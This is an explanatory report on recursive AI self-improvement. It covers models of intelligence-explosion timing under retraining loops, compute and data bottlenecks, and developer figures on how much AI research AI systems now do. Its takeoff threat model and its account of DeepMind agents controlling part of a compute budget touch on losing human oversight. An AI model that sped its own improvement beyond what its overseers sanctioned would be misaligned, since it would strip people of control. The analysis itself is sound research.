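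In the spreadsheet without retraining, all the chips do research and every discovery takes effect at once. In the spreadsheet with retraining, half the chips do research and the other half keep training the existing AI with the latest methods, rather than starting again from random weights. This training changes little at first, because half the chips can perform only 3 × 10^28 FLOP in 60 days, on top of the 10^29 already used. Since better methods get more out of each FLOP, effective training compute rises to 1.6 times its original value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200.

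The outcome depends on how quickly progress accelerates and on how long the first training run took. The table gives the number of months until capability reaches infinity in the model:

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

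Progress also starts faster in the lower rows. If research labour stayed at its first-day level, software would double in 1.4 months in the top row and in half a month in the bottom row.

In the spreadsheets, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20% longer in the first calculation. Davidson attributes the difference to how suddenly AI takes over the research. The first calculation assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs as progress sped up, whereas the spreadsheets assume that progress is already ten times as fast as today while a run still takes 100 days. Retraining therefore causes little delay if automation arrives gradually, but much more if one new model can suddenly do everything, the kind of jump the classical scenarios described.

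Part of the delay in the spreadsheets comes from diverting chips to retraining, rather than from waiting. Retraining takes half the chips, so the total amount of research initially doubles in about 60 days instead of 30. A developer who found a way to keep the AI up to date with fewer chips could use more of them for research.

Davidson concluded that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about three months when it begins, but much more plausible if they already take a month or less. He called the work a rough note and was less confident than usual in its methods. The analysis also leaves out gains from post-training and from running models more efficiently, which he thought could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch.

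### Progress in steps

The growth equation assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. Ord points out that real feedback loops have delays. If somebody points a microphone at a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps too short to notice. A step of AI self-improvement that includes a training run can last months, and a smooth curve then describes the growth poorly.

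Ord therefore counts trips around the loop. If A_n is the system's capability after n trips, the next one gives:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

The function f gives the improvement that a system of a given capability can make, and T_n is the time that generation n takes.

Suppose capability A starts at 1 and each 90-day retraining loop adds f(A) = A² to it. If capability grew continuously instead, following dA/dt = A² with time counted in units of 90 days, it would reach infinity on day 90. With retraining loops, it is only 2 on day 90, then 6 on day 180, 42 on day 270 and 1,806 on day 360, and it passes three million on day 450. It is finite on every date because only finitely many loops have finished by then, and each has added a finite amount.

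Ord turns this into a theorem. Writing ΔA_n for the improvement made in one loop, capability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if:

ΣT_n converges and ΣΔA_n diverges to +∞

Capability passes every finite level within a finite time if and only if infinitely many loops fit into that time and their improvements add up without limit. If the total loop time is infinite, only finitely many loops can happen before any given date. If the improvements have a finite total, capability stays below a fixed limit however many loops there are.

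Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If the nth loop takes 1/n of a year and each loop multiplies capability by 2^A, a factor that quickly becomes unimaginably large, there is still no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, grows without limit. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds just 1/n to capability, there is a singularity even though each loop achieves almost nothing, because the total time is finite and the small gains still add up without limit.

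*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reaches a matching result with a different model. It keeps the smooth research equation but lets each improvement help with research only after a fixed delay. Capability then never reaches infinity in finite time, however strong the feedback. It can still grow very fast, because in the long run the exponent of A is multiplied by a fixed number during each delay. If that number is 1.5 and the delay is 90 days, a system at 10 times its starting level would reach about 32, 178, 2,400 and 115,000 times that level after successive delays, all within a year.

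A fixed training time rules out a singularity, but in both examples a year of 90-day loops is still enough to leave human researchers far behind. Retraining would prevent runaway progress in the everyday sense only if the gains from each loop also stayed small.

### Loops that get shorter by a tenth

If every loop is shorter than the last by a constant proportion, the total time is the length of the first loop divided by that proportion. Loops that start at 90 days and shrink by 10% each time add up to:

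90 + 81 + 72.9 + … = 90 ÷ 0.1 = 900 days

The shrinking is hard to see for a long time and then very abrupt:

| Loops completed | Days since the start | Length of the next loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 days |
| 7 | 470 | 43 days |
| 14 | 694 | 21 days |
| 21 | 801 | 10 days |
| 43 | 890 | 1 day |

Loops shrink to ten days each only after about 800 days. The infinitely many remaining loops would have to happen in the last 100 days, and those shorter than a day in the last ten days.

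Eth and Davidson did the same calculation for training runs alone. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter than the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each is 25% shorter, they fit into eight months. Shortening the runs this way requires the developer to use part of every efficiency gain for speed. In their example, a 30-fold gain could allow a run that takes a third of the time and trains a model with ten times the effective compute.

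The idea goes back at least to 1985, when the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling in computer speed takes two years, the AIs then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit within four years. Ord notes obstacles, including that a factory needs a certain amount of time to produce a new kind of chip.

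But whether the total loop time converges can be a poor guide to what happens in practice. Suppose the nth loop takes 90/n days, so that the loops last 90 days, 45, 30, 22.5 and so on. Their total grows without limit, so by Ord's theorem they can't produce a singularity. Yet they reach a length of one day after about 456 days, roughly half the time that the convergent series needs. The convergent series has the shorter loops only once they are down to about ten minutes, and no training run is likely to be nearly that short. For anyone worried about the next few years, how short the loops can get, and how soon, matters more than whether their total converges.

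### How short a useful loop can be

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Improving AI involves several loops of very different lengths. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips can take decades, and a better pretraining method takes months to produce benefits. A model can redesign its "scaffold", the software around it that supplies its prompts and tools, in seconds.

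Ord argues that the fastest self-improvement loops, which can take seconds, don't escape the problem of retraining because they change only a small part of what makes a system good at research. A fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may find some real improvements, but the model itself gets no cleverer, and after a while it will have made the changes it can think of. This fits the results of Zhang and Li's self-editing model, which had stopped improving by its fifth generation, and the modest gains from Cursor's five-hour updates.

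Fast loops can produce further gains whenever a slow loop finishes, because a newly trained model may find improvements to its scaffold that the old one missed. A long training run would then set off a burst of quick gains, and the size of these bursts would partly determine how much progress depends on the slow loop.

If there is a shortest useful loop, it sets the pace of everything afterwards. Suppose each loop makes the system 20% better:

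| Shortest possible loop | Loops per year | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4 | 2.1-fold |
| 30 days | 12 | 9-fold |
| 10 days | 36 | about 710-fold |

The figure in the last row is probably too high, since ten days leaves less time to find improvements than 90 and the gain per loop would tend to fall. But even a modest change in the minimum loop length or the gain per loop greatly changes the annual result. With a gain of 10% per loop instead of 20%, the ten-day loop gives about a 31-fold improvement a year.

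Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. At first, AI improves exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI systems take over more of the work, each generation takes less time to develop, and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the time per generation nears its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, now at a pace set by machines. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling, which could be well below the limits of intelligence itself. The ceiling might come from the limits of neural networks or from a shortage of training data or chips.

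The third phase depends on each loop multiplying capability by the same factor. If better systems improve by a larger factor in each loop, as in the example with f(A) = A², growth keeps accelerating even after the loops stop getting shorter. A minimum generation time keeps growth finite, but only a limited gain per loop can keep it slow.

Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to a summary of his July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. He accepts that the mathematics doesn't show the process would be manageable, since even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

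### Where the two analyses part

Although their conclusions differ, Davidson and Ord agree that retraining slows self-improvement, that progress can still accelerate, and that the most explosive kind of growth can continue only if training runs keep getting shorter. Davidson's rule that every sixth doubling halves the length of a training run is one way to meet Ord's condition on loop times.

Davidson lets the halving continue until capability reaches infinity, while Ord expects it to stop. Starting from 90 days, three halvings bring a run down to about 11 days, which is roughly the minimum in the earlier example of a run whose 200,000 adjustments have to happen one after another. If a developer could shorten runs no further, progress would by then be about eight times as fast, and faster research alone could never make the cycle shorter than the run. Better methods might also reduce the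 number of adjustments, so the real minimum could be lower, but neither Davidson nor Ord estimates it.

The largest omission from Davidson's models is post-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made its large gain in competition maths in just over eight days of reinforcement learning. If gains like that also make a model better at AI research, a round of self-improvement may already take a week or two, plus the time for testing. But if each base model limits how much post-training can add, the pace of improvement would still depend on pretraining time. Ord's framework can include both kinds of loop, but it uses a single sequence of generation times and doesn't estimate how much each kind contributes.

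A developer can often make a model run more efficiently without new training. If it finds a way to run twice as many copies on the same chips, it immediately has twice as many AI researchers. Davidson's spreadsheet without retraining fits improvements like this, while the one with retraining fits the case where every improvement requires retraining. A real developer would make both kinds, so with the same starting assumptions, the result should fall between five and sixteen months.

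Overlapping training runs can make the self-improvement loop look shorter than it is. If a run takes 90 days and a developer starts one every 45 days, a new model comes out every 45 days. But each model is already halfway through training when the previous one is finished, so the newest model that could have helped plan it is the one released two models earlier, and the loop still takes at least 90 days. The gap of about two months between leading models in late 2026 therefore doesn't show that the loop takes two months.

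Some of the omissions suggest a slower process. In Davidson's spreadsheet, the AI continues training from where it stopped. But if a better method needs a different network design, the developer may have to start from random weights and lose all the earlier training. Both analyses also include little on whether research can keep speeding up when every experiment needs chips that somebody else is already using.

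### What measurements could settle

The most useful measurement would be the generation time, reported separately for pretraining and post-training, which is one reason Ord wants developers to report it. Calculating it requires knowing when a model began to contribute to its successor and when the successor took over the work. A series of such dates would show whether the generation time is getting shorter and, more importantly, whether the shortening is slowing down as it approaches some minimum.

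Developers could also train a model to the same capability every few months, as fast as possible, and record how long it takes. Most published efficiency figures measure FLOP, so they don't show whether a tenfold reduction in FLOP can also make training ten times faster.

A developer could test how much post-training can do without a new base model by having an AI improve the same base model repeatedly and recording when the gains stop. The test should measure the model's improvement at AI research, because a higher score in school maths is weak evidence of whether the next loop will go better than the last.

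The choice of measure can create an apparent singularity when nothing dramatic is happening. Suppose an AI makes a mistake on one task in a hundred, then one in a thousand, then none. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, even though the AI has only become reliable at one kind of work. Ord thinks the same problem affects the "time horizon", a measure of how long a task an AI can complete, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI with an infinite time horizon on one set of computer tasks might still be unable to learn a new job or have an original idea.

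Even a good measure of progress can't show from a short stretch of data whether a singularity lies ahead. If capability grew 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, and ten points faster each month after that, it would grow about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite in finite time. The first three months would still look like the start of a singularity. Ord accepts that a measured r above 1 is some evidence of an explosion, but the equations are extremely sensitive when r is near 1, and measurements of AI capability are rough.

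A long delay makes the early signs even weaker. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a loop in which each gain leads to further gains after a delay, and it separates the speed of progress from the strength of the feedback. Rapid growth doesn't prove that AI is driving its own improvement, since people can produce it by adding researchers and chips. And a loop strong enough to sustain itself may show little sign of this until several delays have passed. In the series where the first loop takes 90 days and each later loop is a tenth shorter than the one before, the fifth loop ends on day 369. If the loops didn't get shorter, it would end on day 450, and a developer whose schedule often slips by a month or two could easily miss the difference.

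## Can research speed up when the supply of chips does not?

A company that needs more chips has to order, house and power them, and outsiders will often find out. Rapid self-improvement would be less visible if better software could speed up research on the chips a company already has. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that a developer could run about twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips away from other work. Eth and Davidson warn that if this were enough to speed up progress, measures based on computing power would quickly go out of date for the leading developers.

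### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

Researchers, human or AI, usually have to train a model to test an idea, and that takes chips. Some people doubt that adding researchers would speed up research without more chips, because they expect most of the extra researchers to end up waiting to run experiments. Others expect the researchers to think harder and run fewer, better experiments.

Economists measure this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 2, a company uses about 2% more chips per researcher when chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers. Above 1, researchers and chips can largely replace each other. Below 1, a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a standard formula to AI research:

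speed of progress = (½ × chips^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is 1 − 1/elasticity, and chips, researchers and speed all start at 1. The number of researchers then rises to 10 while chips stay at 1. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and the speed is (½ + ½ × √10)², or about 4.3. With an elasticity of ½, ρ is −1 and the speed is 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 0.1), or about 1.8.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
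|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI pointed to an estimated elasticity of 0.7 between workers and machinery in American manufacturing. At roughly that value, even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make AI progress less than six times as fast. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, finds such a low ceiling implausible. Studies of this kind often cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to machines, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of having more workers, but not smarter ones. Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips has little effect at first (2.8 versus 3.2 in the table) but a large effect later.

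### One history, two elasticities

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers from what AI companies had bought. They had 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that chips and researchers can easily replace each other.

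But frontier models grew over the same years, and a realistic test of a new idea may have to grow with them. If computing gets ten times cheaper but the test needs a hundred times as much of it, the test costs ten times as much. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, counting experiments near frontier scale instead of raw compute. The cost of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, yet the companies had not replaced experiments with staff. The new estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

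If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion on fixed chips would require each software advance to make the next one so much easier that even a fixed team of human researchers could set off the explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so the likelihood of an explosion on fixed chips depends heavily on which calculation is right.

Neither result is very solid. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments each company could run, which is what the second calculation is about. It is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's later estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The first result is fragile because another way of calculating compute prices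 lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

### Why chips might hold research back

Progress could slow even with an elasticity of exactly 1, where the formula sets no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025) estimate that leading developers spend about two thirds of their research money on compute and one third on people. If those shares reflect how much each contributes, ten times as many researchers using the same chips would produce only about 2.2 times the research effort (10^(1/3)).

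Progress accelerates only if software efficiency doubles more than once each time research effort doubles. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9 doublings across three fields of AI. If only the number of researchers grows, the estimates fall to a third of that, about 0.4 to 0.6.

A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of training runs, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable methods pay off mainly in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

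capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. On a more hopeful reading, researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their supply of chips kept growing, and an AI with a fixed supply might look for methods suited to that. Eth and Davidson raise the opposite possibility, that each increase in scale made new discoveries easy and that researchers working at a fixed scale would soon run out of them.

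### Smaller tests and less waste

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to get more from each chip. They could catch bugs before a run starts, choose ideas more carefully, and stop an experiment as soon as the answer is clear. They could also concentrate on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, which need fewer chips. But the gains from cutting waste are limited. A company that wastes two thirds of its experiments can at most triple the number of useful ones by eliminating that waste.

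Learning from smaller experiments could help for longer. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a test of a given size, so the same chips can run more tests. But if the frontier moves just as fast, the old tests may stop being informative. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson identifies whether the improvements that matter carry over from small models to large ones as a crux of the debate. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

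Davidson's best argument is historical. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over ten years. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic estimate, the elasticity of about zero. It is weaker evidence that research can speed up with a fixed supply of chips, because the total supply of compute grew rapidly throughout that period.

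The forecasts differ less than the arguments behind them. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Anson Ho believes chips will be a strong bottleneck, but he wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that software progress of about that size in a year had roughly a 15% chance.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expects AI to become central to AI research without causing a fast takeoff. He calls this "lossy self-improvement", because more of the added effort is wasted as companies add agents and chips. Some of the loss comes from narrow goals. An agent can work on raising one score, but a leading model has to improve at many things without getting worse at others. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance.

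Large numbers of agents bring losses of their own, since thousands of copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. Lambert compares the problem to Amdahl's law, a rule about dividing up a computing job:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

Here p is the share of the work that n workers can do side by side. If p is 90%, ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish 9.9 times as fast, but no number of workers can finish ten times as fast.

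METR found a similar pattern when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer models may do better.

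Lambert also doubts that companies will give agents billions of dollars' worth of chips that people are competing for. This friction depends on company policy, which can change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding within the company had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how small the losses would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. On Epoch AI's capability index, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that this takes a doubling of research effort. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort again, which means each point must raise it by roughly 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from models about 16 points better than those of early 2025, or 9% per point. The loop therefore seems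 to have been below the threshold, especially since the fourfold figure is probably too high, but the gain per point appears to be rising.

### When the examples run out

Data may be scarce as well. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Software progress includes learning the same things from less data, so the amount of data needed does not have to keep growing.

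Quality is a harder problem. Developers now pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, and they turn existing software into training exercises. Once AI systems outperform the experts, the systems will have to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking longer or by inventing tasks whose answers are easy to check. A new method invented by an AI, such as a successor to the transformer, would also start with almost nothing written about it. Models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about it.

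Forethought expects these handicaps to lengthen every step by about the same proportion, and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. If three steps would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, so progress still accelerates. This conclusion depends heavily on the proportion staying constant. If the first step took 50% longer, but the second took twice as long as it otherwise would and the third about 2.7 times as long, all three would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate.

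Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports several objections. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, argues that much of what an AI researcher must know exists only in people's heads, such as how to run an enormous cluster or coordinate dozens of projects. Recording people at work would take months, the first attempt to learn from the recordings would probably fail, and such delays could add up to years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training tasks for AI developers, says too few experts are available to design them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need vast numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

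Patel's objection applies mostly to work outside AI research. An AI could become far better at improving AI, where it can test its ideas on a computer, and still need years of data to learn other jobs. Reed's objection concerns the research loop itself. Forethought partly agrees. It thinks missing data could significantly delay the first AI able to automate AI research, but it expects the loop to accelerate after that. It also concedes that the loop could fail if algorithms need ever-larger training runs, but counts this as a shortage of compute.

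Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes data work as relying on hunches and luck. While building Tülu 3, an open model, Lambert's team found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved the model's maths. A reader replied that intelligence explosion scenarios concern AI that beats people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. That is a fair point about what such an AI could do, but it doesn't explain how anyone would train it.

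### What to watch for

The clearest test would be to watch a leading developer whose chip supply stayed flat while its AI researchers multiplied. If researchers can replace experiments, its software should improve faster and faster, and its test runs should shrink relative to its largest models. If they can't, it should make easy gains quickly and then slow down, with a growing backlog of good ideas that it lacks the chips to test.

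Chinese developers under export controls come closest to doing research with a fixed supply of chips, and Moonshot expects longer gaps between releases if it loses its overseas computing power. But a developer behind the frontier can copy published methods or distil a stronger model, so its progress would be a poor guide to what research can discover without more chips. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. That weakens the claim that training runs must keep growing for capabilities to improve, but the supply of chips for experiments still grew.

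Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. They would also test whether methods found in small runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies could afford such tests at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

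Outsiders could watch how developers divide their chips between research and customers. Lambert argues that if a little more research compute brought much faster progress, serving customers would become a far lower priority. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025, so it could have doubled its research compute without buying more chips by diverting those that served customers, but the customers would have noticed. If developers needed more outside data, outsiders could see them hire more experts and pay data companies more than the billions of dollars a year they already do. Chip purchases are a less useful sign, because a developer with growing sales would keep buying chips even if it didn't need them for research.

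## How much of AI research do AI systems already do?

Extra AI researchers can speed up progress only if AI systems can do a large part of the research, and developers have begun to publish figures on how much they do. The best-known figure is from Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

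### Code and experiments

The 80% figure counts only code that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Google said in 2024 that AI generated over 25% of its new code, according to Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*. In the same article, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training-data company Mechanize, said models were very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks on their own.

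The share of AI research that AI systems do has changed quickly. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended problems Anthropic's staff gave it rose from less than 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026. A Claude model graded these sessions, so the figures depend on how well it recognises failures.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day a person worked. Before June, agents worked fewer hours in total than people did. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. An hour of agent time may achieve far more or far less than an hour of human work, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents do three quarters of the research.

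OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per person running them reached a record in August 2026, though the company had far more compute than in 2025, which would have raised the number anyway. OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

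At Google DeepMind, agents control part of the computing budget for developing the next Gemini model. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the company, described the arrangement on its podcast, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*. The agents decide which experiments to run, manage the budget and carry out the work. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects had doubted that companies would give agents billions of dollars' worth of chips. Google has not disclosed what share of the budget the agents control or which experiments it covers, so the arrangement could range from a few small tests to a large part of the programme.

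### What people still do

People still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that its agents' output grew in every type of work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the total.

Anthropic has also tried to measure whether Claude could take over some of the judgement. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. They gave Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%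 in April 2026.

These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the comparison favours the model. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model that wins 64% of the time when researchers choose badly and 20% when they choose well would win more than half overall only if researchers chose badly in about two thirds of their decisions.

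In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic began to report how much of its research is led by AI. AI led 26% of the company's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). By "leading", Anthropic means that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. Claude was already writing over 80% of Anthropic's code in May, but people still led roughly three quarters of the research in September.

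### Training that AI has made cheaper

The clearest case of an AI speeding up its own training is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses Gemini models to search for better algorithms. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the large multiplications used in training Gemini, which made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

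The two figures imply that the operation took up only about 5% of the training time, which is why the overall gain was so small. A 100-day run would finish one day sooner. Halving the run would take 69 such improvements, each cutting another 1% from the already shortened run.

AI can also save time without making the calculation more efficient. At Anthropic, a routine software upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Repairs like this shorten the time between having an idea and seeing the result, but measures of algorithmic efficiency don't capture them.

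Much larger gains have come from work on small models. The most striking is Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's training-code test, but Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The result depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and a company has usually already worked hard on the code for its most expensive runs.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a broader test, in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score is the share of the gap that a method closes between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would have closed half the gap.

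Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed the ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings with each other, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Like many improvements found at small scale, the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

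### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Even if all the extra code were useful, Amdahl's law would limit the gain, because writing code is only one part of research. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time between an idea and a tested improvement, and the rest goes to waiting for experiments, checking results and deciding what to do next. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the whole process takes 65% as long (60% + 40% ÷ 8), so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. If coding took no time, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

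Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic had been putting off this kind of work, so that estimate doesn't measure how much sooner its next model will be ready.

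The extra output can also create new delays. Anthropic found that people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so the company now has Claude check every proposed change. After testing this automated reviewer on past changes, Anthropic estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website. Staff also have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

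Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured a similar gap in software development more widely. According to MIT Sloan, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Software releases differ from research results, but both come at the end of a long process in which coding is only one step.

### How much faster is research going?

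AI developers have asked their staff how much AI increases their output. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but people may still be poor judges of how much time AI saves them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised this concern about an earlier Anthropic survey.

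The best outside estimate is much lower than fourfold. METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026, with more access than outsiders usually get, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). By the same arithmetic as before, AI would double the pace if it made 57% of the work eight times as fast and left the rest unchanged. But added staff and chips may explain part of the doubling.

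Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Public tests of AI models are a poor measure of how much AI research the models do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that test scores may not reflect how much work AI does in practice, or whether it speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. The tests are also becoming too easy. Mythos Preview could already handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant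 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 models' abilities in AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

AI systems could substantially speed up AI research before they can do all of it. METR objected in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the company had overlooked this possibility. A developer could be moving two or three times as fast as before while its staff still make every important decision.

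### Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement

AI companies don't agree on what "recursive self-improvement" means. ABC News reports that some use it whenever AI contributes to improving AI, while others use it only when AI does so without people. Google DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu seems to have used it both ways within a few days. He first said on DeepMind's podcast that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he then told the Financial Times it was a major factor in the company's recent progress, meaning that AI systems were helping scientists design, train and debug new models.

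The official documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, lists Google's safety thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

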